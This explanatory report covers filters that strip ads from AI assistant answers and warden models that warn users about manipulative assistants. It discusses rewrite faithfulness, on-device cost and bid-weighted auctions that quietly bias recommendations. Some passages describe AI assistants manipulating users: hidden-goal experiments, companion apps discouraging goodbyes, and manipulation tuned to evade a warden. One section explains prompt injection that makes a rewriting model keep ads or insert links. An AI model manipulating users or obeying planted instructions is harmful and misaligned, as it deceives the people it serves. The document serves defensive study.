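| Rewrite the sentence | "The spray is a naloxone product, available the same day." | The brand name is missing, and a pharmacy's promise now looks like a general fact |
| Flag the sentence | The original sentence with "possible ad" beside it | The user still reads the ad and may doubt the right medicine |

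If the filter only cuts text, everything left on the screen comes from the assistant, so the filter can't invent a dose or a side effect. It can still change the meaning by removing a condition or a warning. Cutting fails when the same words are both the ad and the answer, because each token has only one label and no label covers both. This problem rarely appears in the test data, because the researchers' models added each ad to an answer that was already complete.

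A filter could use the question to decide which names to keep. If the user asks for the name of a medicine, the filter would keep the name and remove only the pharmacy. This would work for Narcan. But when someone asks which laptop to buy, any laptop the assistant names answers the question, so the filter would let through many of the ads that matter most to advertisers.

Rewriting can save a sentence that cutting would break, but it can fail in more ways. In a related task, *R^3* (2026) trains a model to rewrite advertising copy that breaks advertising rules. The rewrite must remove the violation without contradicting the original meaning or changing the rest of the copy. The training instructions include a warning about "pseudo-compliance", in which a rewrite appears to follow the rules but still breaks them. The rewritten Narcan sentence and the cleaned pizza recipe both fail this way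 because they drop the seller's name but keep the claim.

Flagging is the safest choice when losing a correct name could hurt someone. A filter could also blur the suspect phrase, as *AI AdBlocker (Experimental)* does with parts of a web page that match its user's rules, and let the user click to reveal it. This would hide the ad without deleting anything, but someone looking for the name of an overdose medicine would lose time on the extra click.

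A sensible filter might cut an ad that fills a whole sentence, suggest a rewrite when an ad shares a sentence with useful information, and flag passages about subjects like medicine without editing them. It would therefore have to recognise the subject as well as the ad.

### How often small models get a rewrite wrong

Small language models make many mistakes when they restate a text, and the smallest make the most. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared how two of Meta's Llama models summarized texts from three standard collections. One has about 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the other has 8 billion. The table shows the share of summaries that were unfaithful to the text.

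| Texts | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| News articles (CNNDM) | 64% | 17% |
| Chat conversations (SAMSum) | 83% | 30% |
| News articles, very short summaries (XSum) | 70% | 25% |

The small model's errors were also larger. In its unfaithful summaries of chats, an average of 42.6% of the tokens were made up, compared with 22.9% for the larger model.

A filter should do better than these figures because it can leave most of an answer unchanged, while a summary has to compress the whole text. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones of the same size are likely to be more accurate. Even so, a model small enough to run comfortably on a phone may be a poor choice for rewriting medical advice.

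Larger models often change more than they need to. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) compared how people and language models edit arguments to make them more appropriate for a discussion. The models tended to scatter changes through the text and noticeably alter its meaning, while people made self-contained edits that preserved it.

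*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found a similar problem in models that repair code. A model may fix the error but also rewrite working code around it, and these unnecessary changes are easy to miss because the result can still pass every test. An answer can likewise read well after a filter has changed facts unrelated to the ad.

Better instructions and training can reduce unnecessary changes. In the study of code repair, telling models to preserve the original code substantially reduced such changes for most of them. *HyperEdit* (2025) describes a model with 3 billion parameters, trained to edit part of a text and leave the rest unchanged. It scored 50% higher, in relative terms, than a general model with 14 billion. A small model that specialises in removing ads might therefore beat a much larger general one, as small specialised detectors have done.

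Ziegenbein and colleagues trained their model to suggest edits one sentence at a time, so that the user can accept or reject each one. After several rounds, the arguments were almost as appropriate as after a full rewrite. In a filter, this would let the user see that an edit would remove "Narcan" and reject it, but the user would have to read the ad to decide.

Another model asked to check the rewrite can miss a change in meaning, especially if the surrounding text has changed too. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted small changes of meaning in scientific texts on 80 topics, such as changes to how certain a claim was, how often something happened or how precise a figure was. Four models judged each change twice, once on its own and once with the surrounding text also rewritten. The changed sentence was identical both times, but the models wrongly approved it 23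 to 60 percentage points more often when the surrounding text was rewritten. A short checklist of the specific claims in the original reduced these false approvals by 24 to 76 points.

The simplest protection is to let the model rewrite only the sentence with the ad. An ordinary program can then compare the rest of the answer with the original, character by character, and reject the result if anything there has changed. The rewritten sentence still needs a check, but it is much shorter than the whole answer.

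### Instructions hidden in the answer

An attacker can also make a rewriting model fail by planting an instruction in the answer it rewrites. The instruction could come from an ad, or from a web page whose text the assistant copied. A language model receives its instructions as text, so it may treat the planted one as if it came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposes that software treat anything a model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted too. If the rewriting model followed an instruction hidden in the answer, it could keep an ad, add a false claim or insert a link. The user would be more likely to believe the result because it had come through a filter.

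Willison makes an exception for a model that sorts text into a fixed set of categories, because ordinary software can check that the output is one of them. A token classifier fits this exception because it can only return labels, which the filter uses to mark or cut words already in the answer. A cleverly worded passage can't make the classifier write a new sentence, but it may still cause wrong labels, so that the filter misses an ad or deletes honest text.

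A filter that does rewrite can limit the damage. Willison advises against giving a model that reads untrusted text any tools an attacker could abuse. If the model also handles private data, it shouldn't be able to create links or load external images, because a web address can carry that data to someone else's server. A rewriting model doesn't need to send email or open files, and the software around it can delete any link that wasn't in the original answer.

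In Willison's design, a second model can use tools but never reads what the first model writes. In April 2025 Willison added a note that Google DeepMind had found a potential flaw in this design and developed a stronger one. A personal filter can be simpler because it needs no tools, but the user still reads whatever it writes, and separating the models does not protect a person from convincing text.

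### Running the filter on a phone or laptop

The detectors from the previous section are small for language models. MiniLM has about 23 million parameters, BERT and MPNet have nearly 110 million each, and ModernBERT has 149 million. At one byte per parameter, a common form of compression, ModernBERT needs about 150 megabytes of memory and MiniLM needs 23.

Speed matters as well as memory. A detector needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so ModernBERT needs about 120 billion to process a 400-token answer. A device that can sustain a trillion operations a second would take about an eighth of a second. An old phone with a tenth of that speed would take more than a second and use more of its battery. A phone that can't run these detectors at all would have to use the much weaker word-based ones.

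Models of this size and larger already run in browsers. privacyshield-ai's *Privacy Firewall V2* is a Chrome extension that runs a BERT model on the pages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It looks for names and other private details in what the user is about to send, and the user can choose whether it blocks them or only shows a warning. *Minus-v0.1*, a 450-million-parameter model, identifies web ads from screenshots in the browser and covers them with language flashcards.

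Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, worked on a machine-learning ad blocker in 2021 and 2022. According to Ad-Shield, which helps publishers show ads to people with ad blockers, the results were promising, but the blocker used too much processing power, memory and battery to be practical outside the lab. It had to analyse the structure and network activity of whole web pages, whereas a filter for assistants only has to check a few paragraphs of text. *Beyond Filter Lists* (Topciu, 2025) presents a more recent attempt by AdGuard, a prototype extension that adds a language model to ordinary web ad blocking.

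Rewriting is much slower than detection because the model produces one token at a time, and for each token the device reads nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. The table lists estimates of the shortest possible rewriting times on a phone that reads 60 gigabytes a second and stores each parameter in one byte. The times don't include the model's initial reading of the answer.

| Size of rewriting model | Memory | 400-token answer | 30-token sentence |
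|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters | 1.2 GB | 8 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 3 billion | 3 GB | 20 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 8 billion | 8 GB | 53 seconds | 4 seconds |

A laptop with twice the memory speed would take half as long. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter would also halve the time and memory needed, usually with some loss of quality. The 8-billion-parameter model, which made far fewer errors in the summaries, would still be awkward to run on many phones.

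It therefore makes sense to run a small detector on every answer and run the rewriting model only when the detector finds something to remove. Rewriting one sentence takes a second or two, and most answers would need no rewriting.

### Waiting for the answer

Assistants normally show their answers word by word as the model writes them. A filter that waits for the complete text prevents this. If the assistant produces 50 tokens a second, the user would look at an empty screen for eight seconds before the filter could start on a 400-token answer.

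The filter could instead hold back one sentence at a time. At the same speed, a 25-token sentence takes half a second. The user would hardly notice the delay after the first sentence, because the text would still arrive faster than most people read. This suits the sentence classifiers, which compare each sentence with the one before it and so don't need the rest of the answer.

The more accurate token classifiers are harder to use this way because they rely on the context of the whole answer. A filter could rerun ModernBERT on the text so far after each new sentence. For a 400-token answer in 16 sentences, this would take about a trillion operations, or one second of work on the faster device above, spread over the eight seconds. But the detector would have to classify each sentence before the next one arrived, and the published tests don't measure how many more ads it would miss as a result.

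A filter that only flags ads can avoid the wait by showing the text immediately and adding its marks at the end. This works less well for a filter that removes them, since the user may already have read the ad, and the text would jump when a passage disappeared.

### The LLM Ad Blocker extension

Fastino's Chrome extension avoids the problems of rewriting by hiding what it identifies as advertising. Its model, GLiNER, takes a list of categories along with the text, so users can switch from people and places to products and sponsors without retraining it.

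The Chrome store lists version 1.0.0 of the extension, last updated on February 15, 2026. Its package is 9.37 kilobytes, too small to contain a language model. If GLiNER runs in the browser, as Fastino says, the extension must download the model separately.

The listing describes GLiNER as accurate and "high-precision" but gives no figures. The extension's five-star rating comes from two people. Fastino trained the model with its own tool, Pioneer. Pioneer's *Fine-tune GLiNER with a single prompt* reports a gain of 12.9 percentage points from such training, but on a banking task, which gives little idea of how well the extension handles ads.

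Anyone could test this on the public Webis datasets, which include thousands of answers without ads. Those answers would reveal more than the ones with ads, because a model that just looks for product names will also find them in honest recommendations. In the coffee example, the extension would have to hide the Bird & Blend tea bottle and leave the OXO, County Line Kitchen and Braun coffee makers visible.

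## Can a weaker model protect people from manipulation that is not advertising?

In one experiment, warnings from a second, weaker AI model more than halved the success of a manipulative assistant. The warnings also discouraged some people from following good advice from an honest assistant. Small classifiers that label manipulation from the text alone are much less accurate than the best ad detectors.

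### How persuasive AI models have become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and then rated it again. The AI models moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI model raised it by 21 pence.

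The AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters with extra coaching and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were hardly more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false.

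Among people the researchers asked again 5 to 10 months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These results are a problem for filters because much of this persuasion consists of plain factual statements. A filter that screens for guilt-tripping or flattery would let them through. Checking the statements requires factual knowledge, and small models contain less of it than large ones. A filter could instead shorten the assistant's answers so that they contain fewer claims. That might help, but the experiment changed the speed of the replies as well as their length, so it doesn't show the effect of shortening alone.

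### The same sentence can be honest or manipulative

Suppose an assistant tells someone choosing a mortgage, "You should decide this week, because the rate goes up on Friday." This is useful advice if the rate does go up, but if it doesn't, the assistant has invented a deadline to rush the user. Even if the deadline is real, the assistant may be deliberately not mentioning a cheaper mortgage elsewhere because the assistant's provider earns a commission on this one.

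The sentence is identical in all three cases, so a filter would need information about the lender's plans, the provider's commission and the rest of the market to tell them apart. Ads are easier to detect because a promotion usually has to name what it promotes. Researchers can also get reliable labels by inserting the ads themselves.

Researchers usually rely on people's judgement to identify manipulation, and people disagree. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, wanted a classifier that could name the manipulative tactics in an assistant's replies. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies. Their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a language model did the same task, its agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely above chance.

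Current models also seem to avoid the most obvious tactics. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 13 models held 13,000 conversations with a simulated user, and another model scored each conversation for 15 manipulative tactics. It found no flat denial of facts. Telling users what they wanted to hear was among the most common tactics, and confusing the issue was also fairly common. The scoring model could also read the assistant's private reasoning, which helped it identify hidden intentions, whereas a filter on the user's device normally gets only the finished reply.

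Even a correct label of manipulation may be a poor guide to harm. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured how far people's beliefs moved in 1,035 conversations with AI models. The manipulative tactics that existing methods identified did not correlate with the size of the change. Language models' direct predictions of the change correlated with it only moderately, at about 0.3 to 0.5.

Manipulation is easier to label when the situation makes the user's aim clear. For example, De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps reply to farewells. Someone who says goodbye wants to leave, so a reply that makes leaving harder works against that aim. The two raters' agreement scores ranged from 0.91 to 1 across the apps. Manipulative tactics appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to farewells, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's. A small classifier trained only on farewells might work well,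 but it would miss manipulation in the rest of the conversation.

### Small classifiers

Early work used conversations between people. For *MentalManip* (2024), Wang, Yang and colleagues collected 4,000 dialogues from film scripts and had three people judge whether each one contained manipulation. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) added 5,000 dialogues from web videos, which have the hesitations and interruptions that scripts leave out.

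For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had three large models write conversations between a chatbot and a user, and people reviewed 553 of them. In one scenario, an assistant for families at an airport makes parents feel guilty so that they will buy a faster route through security. Some prompts asked the chatbot to use a particular tactic like this, some asked it only to be persuasive, and others asked it to be helpful. Reviewers saw manipulation in 84% of the conversations where a tactic was prescribed, 75% of those where the chatbot was asked only to be persuasive, and 10% of those where it was asked to be helpful. A company that tells its chatbot to be persuasive may therefore get manipulation without asking for it.

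*Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* (Deol, Contro and Brandão, 2025) covers a narrower problem that overlaps with advertising. The researchers generated 630 conversations in which a chatbot recommended a product at the user's request, recommended one without being asked, or recommended nothing, and a detector had to tell the three cases apart.

The table compares the best small detector from each study with a much larger model. None of the larger models had been trained for the task, although both versions of GPT-4 were given a few examples first.

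| Study | Small detector | Its score | Larger model | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | RoBERTa, about 125 million parameters | 77% correct | GPT-4 Turbo | 72% correct |
| Contro and colleagues | BERT with an added layer that reads sentences in order | F1 of 0.61 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | F1 of 0.62 |
| Deol and colleagues | Sentence model with a similar layer, about 400 megabytes | 79% correct | GPT-4 | 86% correct |

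All three small detectors could run on an ordinary laptop and come close to or beat much larger models, but the scores are still poor. About 69% of the film dialogues in the test contained manipulation, so a program that always answered "manipulative" would have been right that often. RoBERTa was right 77% of the time, and its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless dialogues.

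Larger models had the same weakness. GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 of 899 harmless film dialogues as manipulative, and Llama 2 7B, which could run on a laptop, flagged 895. The researchers had picked these dialogues partly because they contained phrases that manipulators often use, so ordinary conversation should cause fewer mistakes. The models also often labeled rude dialogue as manipulative.

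The F1 score of 0.61 for the chatbot conversations is an average over seven tactics and a general label for manipulation. On the general label alone, the small detector scored 0.81 and Gemini 0.91. Flagging every conversation would have scored about 0.80, because reviewers had judged roughly two thirds of them manipulative. The small detector wrongly flagged more than four in ten of the harmless conversations, whereas the best ad detector wrongly flagged about one answer in 500. Contro and colleagues concluded that none of their detectors was ready for real use, because false alarms would probably outnumber correct ones.

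Deol's team had an easier task, since anyone who reads the conversation can see whether the user asked for a recommendation. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so 79% is a good result for a small model. But this detector doesn't judge whether a recommendation is honest. If the user asks for a laptop recommendation and the assistant pushes a bad one, the correct label is still "solicited".

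### The warden experiment

A warden writes private warnings to the user in its own words, so unlike a classifier, it can comment on a particular decision instead of choosing from a list of tactics. Wachowiak and colleagues told theirs to warn the user only when it saw clear signs of manipulation, such as false urgency or growing pressure after the user had resisted. Each warning had two or three sentences and one concrete suggestion.

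The researchers recruited 120 people online and gave each four decisions to make with an AI assistant's help. The assistant had a hidden goal in two of the decisions, chosen at random, and was honest in the other two. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions, while the others had none. The manipulative assistant was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

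Participants made the choice that the manipulative assistant was steering them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The table shows the reduction for each decision.

| Decision | What the manipulative assistant wanted | Reduction with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three funds to invest in | A worse fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points |
| What files a coding assistant may open | Everything in the user's home folder | 39 points |
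| Which plan to present to a board | The bold plan, though it might pay less | 38 points |
| Which of two candidates to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points |

The first three reductions were statistically significant, but the one for hiring was not. In each scenario, only about 30 people with a warden and 30 without one faced a manipulative assistant, so a 19-point difference could be chance. Hiring may also be harder to protect, because people can honestly disagree about which candidate is better, which leaves a warden less to point to. By contrast, giving away a whole home folder to build a simple website is plainly excessive, and participants could calculate the funds' payoffs.

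The 65.4% figure may overstate how many minds the assistant changed. Some participants might have made the same choice anyway, and the study had no group that decided without an assistant. This doesn't affect the comparison between people with and without a warden, because both groups faced the same kind of assistant.

Each participant had two conversations with a manipulative assistant. In one of them, the researchers gave the assistant the participant's personality scores and answers to questions about computers and investing. This did not significantly improve the assistant's success, but the estimates ranged from 19 points worse to 20 points better, so the study was too small to rule out an effect.

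### Good advice that people rejected

When the assistant was honest, success meant the participant made the sensible choice, such as hiring the stronger candidate. The warden reduced the success rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

In the investment task, for example, a fund called Anchor had the best expected return, and honest assistants recommended it. The warden warned one participant that the assistant was "consistently emphasizing Anchor". That was true, but the advice was good. In the hiring task, an honest assistant raised doubts about the participant's preferred candidate, and the warden described this as an attempt to undermine the decision. A good adviser sometimes has to disagree with people, and a warden can easily wrongly flag that as pressure.

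Some of the caution did little harm. When an honest coding assistant asked to read a folder, people with a warden often offered to send only the file it needed, which was arguably safer. In the board task, the warden made people slightly more likely to choose the better plan, even when the assistant was honest.

Half of the conversations in the study were manipulative. If manipulation is rarer in everyday use, the warden has fewer chances to help and more chances to get in the way. Suppose a share *p* of conversations is manipulative, and a bad decision costs the same whatever caused it. The warden prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations and causes 8.6 in every 100 honest ones, so its benefits and costs are equal when:

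35 × *p* = 8.6 × (1 − *p*)

This gives a *p* of about 0.20. If fewer than one conversation in five is manipulative, the warden causes more bad decisions than it prevents. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were manipulative, the warden would prevent 35 bad decisions in those and cause about 850 in the 9,900 honest ones.

This calculation is rough. The 8.6 points come from a small sample, and the researchers treated this part of the study as exploratory. They also chose decisions in which someone might plausibly manipulate the user, and a warden should intervene less on a recipe or a grammar question. The harms also differ in size. It may be worth nudging many people toward a slightly worse fund to stop one person from losing their savings. But if one conversation in a hundred is manipulative, each bad decision prevented would have to matter about 24 times as much as each one caused.

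A warden therefore makes most sense where manipulation is common or very harmful. On PolyBuzz, 59% of farewells drew a manipulative reply, well above the threshold of one in five. On Flourish none did, so every warning about a farewell would have been a mistake.

### Weak and strong wardens

A warden on a phone would be much weaker than the assistant it watches. To find out how much this matters, Wachowiak and colleagues replaced the people with language models and ran thousands of conversations in 14 scenarios. In one scenario, a sales representative pushes a charity to buy a premium plan, and in another, an AI system asks its safety operator for internet access.

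The study used seven model families, each with a strong, a medium and a weak model. The strong model played the manipulator, and the weak one played the target, the person making the decision. Any of the three could be the warden.

| Warden | Manipulator's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak | 13.5% |
| Middling | 12.8% |
| Strong | 10.8% |

Most of the benefit came from having any warden at all. The strong warden was significantly better than the weak one, but only by 2.7 points. The weak warden was the same model as the target, so it knew nothing that the target didn't. Perhaps it did better because it didn't have to carry on the conversation as well.

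Only some of the seven weak models are small enough to run at home. Three of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are available only as cloud services, and two others have 24 billion parameters or more. The most relevant result for a local filter comes from Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters that anyone can download. In a separate test, the researchers paired the three strongest manipulators with the three most easily influenced targets and tried each family's weak model as the warden. Gemma 3 4B and Claude Haiku 4.5 best balanced stopping manipulation with leaving honest advice alone.

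At one byte per parameter, Gemma 3 4B needs about 4 gigabytes of memory. On the phone assumed in the previous section, it could write about 15 tokens a second, so a 60-token warning would take four seconds. In the simulations, models without built-in reasoning also wrote private notes before each message. Two hundred tokens of notes would add 13 seconds on the phone, or about half that on a laptop with twice the memory speed. The user can read the assistant's reply in the meantime, so the delay matters less for a warden than for a filter that rewrites the text.

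The over-caution was worse in the simulations. Wardens reduced honest assistants' success by 14.8 points and manipulators' success by 22.3. By the same calculation, manipulation would have to make up about 40% of conversations before the warden did more good than harm.

Another option, which needs no second model, is to tell the target to be careful. The researchers instructed target models to look out for urgency, guilt, flattery and claims of authority, and to ask for evidence. This worked nearly as well as some of the wardens, but several others worked better. A short checklist might help people in a similar way, but the study with people did not include one.

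### From the experiments to real assistants

The manipulative assistant in these studies was an ordinary model instructed to pursue a hidden goal, and nobody had trained it to get past the warden. A company that wanted to manipulate users could download Gemma 3 4B, test conversations against it and keep the approaches that triggered no warning, much as an advertiser can test drafts against an ad detector. Manipulation may even be easier to hide than advertising, because an advertiser has to mention the product, while a manipulator can switch from guilt to selective facts and still reach the same goal.

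The strongest evidence also comes from a cloud model. Gemini 2.5 Flash served as the warden for the people in the study, while Gemma 3 4B, the local model, advised only simulated targets. No single target model made decisions much like the participants', and when the assistant was manipulative, the simulated targets followed the warden's advice far more closely than people did. A small warden that protects a language model may therefore protect a person less, because a person can ignore its advice.

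Participants also received the candidates' profiles or the funds' payoffs, so judging the assistant's advice took little outside knowledge. In a real conversation about a pension or a medical treatment, the warden might need facts that a small model doesn't have, and looking them up online would reveal part of a private conversation. The study covered single conversations of 9 to 11 turns, but a provider could spread its influence over many conversations.

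*AI Watchdog* (2026) offers some further support. The researchers compared nine models with publicly available weights and chose one to check each of an assistant's replies for manipulative design tricks. They tested different kinds of alert on 150 people. Without alerts, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. When an alert appeared at the moment of the trick, they followed 53.7%. The warden study found a larger reduction, but the two studies used different tasks and measures, so the figures don't show that wardens are better.

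### Do warnings work because of what they say?

A warning could help because it contains good advice, or because any warning makes people more careful. If the benefit comes only from added caution, a reminder at the top of the screen might be enough, but it would make people just as wary of honest advice.

Wachowiak and colleagues tested whether the content of the warden's messages matters by replacing them, in simulations, with a fixed notice that the conversation was risky. The manipulator succeeded 23 percentage points less often with the warden's own messages than with the fixed notice. The content may matter less to people than to the simulated targets, which followed advice very closely.

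The content of the warnings seems to matter, because they include arguments about the decision itself. In the investment task, the warden told a participant to stick to their own calculation of the expected return. In the file task, it explained that a website project didn't need access to everything in the home folder. These arguments would be useful even if the assistant had made an honest mistake, so part of the warden's success may come from having a second adviser. To test this, researchers could give some participants a second assistant that offers its own opinion and never mentions manipulation.

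This could also explain why the warden helped people while the classifier that Smith's team tried was almost useless. The warden only had to detect that the assistant was recommending a bad choice, whereas the classifier had to identify the right tactic.

Smith and colleagues tested what warnings can do when the labels are right. They had 488 people ask an AI model for advice on a topic such as managing money, and told the model to push each person toward a harmful belief. Before each reply, the model chose its tactic and hidden motive. For about half of the participants, an interface called DISARM used this plan to tag the manipulative replies. These participants could click on a reply to see the suspect words, the name of the tactic and the motive.

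On a scale from 0 to 100, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points toward the harmful belief, and people with it moved 3.3, a reduction of 78%. This shows that good warnings can protect people if the software has the manipulator's plan. A filter on the user's device would not have that plan, and the researchers' classifier failed when they tried to work from the text. They also tested only a manipulative assistant, so the study doesn't show how many people would reject honest advice after a false alarm.

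It is also unclear whether DISARM's effect came from its content or just its presence. After the assistant's third reply, everyone who had DISARM saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. That notice alone might account for much of the effect, and the researchers did not test DISARM's parts separately.

*AI Watchdog* gives mixed evidence on whether alerts work simply by making people more careful. Alerts changed what participants did even though 80% of them never used the option to flag a manipulative reply, which fits that explanation. But only one kind of alert significantly reduced how often they followed bad recommendations. It appeared at the right moment and didn't add a step designed to make people stop and think. If any alert were enough, the others should have worked too, although with about 30 people in each group the study could easily have missed a smaller effect.

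### Would people keep heeding the warnings?

All of these studies measured the effect of warnings within a single session. People who use an assistant every day might see hundreds of warnings, and if most are wrong, they have good reason to stop reading them. Smith and colleagues point to research on computer security warnings, which people learn to ignore after seeing them often. In tests of an early version of DISARM, participants already found its constant side panel overwhelming and rarely used it.

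A warning doesn't always lead people to resist, either. Smith's team read all 1,927 messages from the people who had DISARM. In about 40% of them, the person just continued the conversation. People disputed the assistant's statements roughly six times as often as they questioned its motives. The researchers worry that a warning system could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative assistant, when the best response might be to leave.

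A warden could interrupt less often by showing only high-risk warnings. In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, wardens rated the risk as high more than twice as often in manipulative conversations than in honest ones, but medium-risk warnings were more common in honest conversations. Hiding the medium-risk warnings would remove many false alarms and probably let some manipulation through, but the researchers did not test how this would change people's decisions.

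## What kinds of influence cannot be seen in a single answer?

The detectors described so far look for signs in the text, such as a product name, glowing praise or an appeal to guilt. An assistant can also influence people by leaving out a rival product, changing the order of the options, or recommending one brand slightly more often. These methods need not produce a suspicious sentence, because an honest assistant could have written the same answer.

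Suppose many people ask an assistant which robot vacuum to buy, and the good choices are the fictional brands Aster, Birch and Cedar. A provider with a commercial deal with Aster could make its assistant skip Cedar, list Aster first, or name Aster in 25% of answers instead of 20%. A filter reading one of these answers would find a sensible recommendation of a decent product. It could notice that Cedar was missing only if it had information about the market, and even then the omission might be innocent, because no assistant can mention every product.

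Chatbots have left out options in practice. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides. *AP warns* (2025) reports that the same two parties, PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, came first in more than 56% of cases. Several other parties were practically invisible, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam (2025). A voter who saw only one of these recommendations could not have detected the pattern.

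*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the effect of order. Participants chose an e-book to keep from a catalog in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first and described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one, compared with the 20% expected by chance. An ordinary search page that also moved sponsored books up produced 22.4%, a difference from the chatbot that could be chance. Participants almost never noticed the chatbot's ordering. Their accuracy at identifying the sponsored books was 3.6%, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

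A filter can shuffle a list of products, which counters a paid ranking without having to detect it. But the user then also loses honest rankings that put the best option first. Shuffling can't restore a product the assistant left out, and it doesn't change how often the assistant names a brand.

### Auctions that sell a change in probability

In some proposed auctions, advertisers buy a separate passage in the answer. In two other designs, they buy a change in the probabilities a language model uses to choose its words.

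Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, most of whom worked at Google, proposed an auction for every token. Each advertiser has its own language model, which gives a probability to each possible next token. The auction averages these probabilities, weighted by the advertisers' bids:

q(t) = [b₁ × p₁(t) + … + bₙ × pₙ(t)] / (b₁ + … + bₙ)

Here pᵢ(t) is the probability that advertiser *i*'s model gives to token *t*, bᵢ is that advertiser's bid, and q(t) is the resulting probability. The system draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

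The researchers designed this for a space set aside for advertising, where an airline and a resort might share one ad. But a provider could apply the formula to the answer itself by including its honest model as one of the participants. Suppose the answer has reached "I would buy the", and the honest model gives Aster a probability of 20%, Birch 50% and Cedar 30%. Aster's own model gives them 90%, 5% and 5%. If the honest model has 13 times the weight of Aster's bid, the result for Aster is:

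(13 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.90) / 14 = 0.25

Birch falls to about 47% and Cedar to 28%. Every brand remains a normal thing for the assistant to recommend.

The researchers also describe a version that averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

ln q(t) = [b₁ × ln p₁(t) + … + bₙ × ln pₙ(t)] / (b₁ + … + bₙ) − C

The constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, Aster ends up at 24.4%, almost the same as before. The two formulas differ more when a brand would be out of place. If the honest model gave Aster only 0.1%, simple averaging would raise that to 6.5%, while averaging logarithms would raise it to about 0.2%. A provider that wanted to avoid strange recommendations would therefore prefer to average logarithms. But with that formula, a higher bid doesn't always bring the result closer to what the advertiser wants, which makes it harder to charge advertisers.

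With simple averaging, an advertiser pays only when its bid changes the token. To check this, the system keeps the random draw fixed and works out which token would have come up if the advertiser had bid nothing. The provider would therefore know which words the bids had changed, but the user's filter would receive only the text.

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, designed an auction that weighs whole answers instead of tokens. Each advertiser gives every possible answer a reward, which is how much that answer is worth to it. The provider then looks for the mix of answers, π, that maximises:

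J(π) = average total reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the honest model's mix of answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new mix has moved from the honest one and is zero if they are identical. The number τ sets the price of moving away. This penalty makes large shifts expensive, but there is no fixed maximum. The best mix is:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / τ) / Z

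The formula multiplies the honest probability of each answer *y* by a factor that grows with the answer's total reward r(y). Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In practice, the system writes about 20 candidate answers, weights them this way and draws one at random. The researchers estimate that this takes about as much computing as five ordinary queries.

Suppose Aster's reward is 0.288 × τ for any answer that names it and zero for the rest. The factor exp(0.288) is about 4/3, so the share of answers that name Aster becomes:

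(0.20 × 4/3) / (0.20 × 4/3 + 0.80) = 0.25

If the provider doubles τ, the share is only 22.4%. The reward depends only on whether the answer names Aster, so among answers that name it, each wording is as common as it is among the honest model's answers that name it. A filter can't learn anything from these answers except that they name Aster.

Soumalias and colleagues give an example that is much easier to spot. A user asks how to learn a musical instrument online, and the answer recommends two invented companies, MusicMastery and InstaTune. The honest model would hardly ever have named these companies, so the researchers prompted the model that wrote the candidate answers to mention them. An ad detector would have a good chance of catching these recommendations. The influence is hard to see only when the honest model would often have named the brand anyway.

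### How many answers would reveal the bias?

Someone who collects enough answers can detect the extra recommendations of Aster. Suppose the honest rate is known to be 20%, and a tester wants no more than a 5% chance of accusing an honest assistant and an 80% chance of catching one that names Aster 25% of the time. The standard formula for the number of answers is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.842 × √(0.25 × 0.75)) / (0.25 − 0.20)]² ≈ 420

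The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the bias. In 420 answers, an honest assistant would name Aster 84 times on average, and the biased one 105 times. The tester would raise an alarm at 98 or more.

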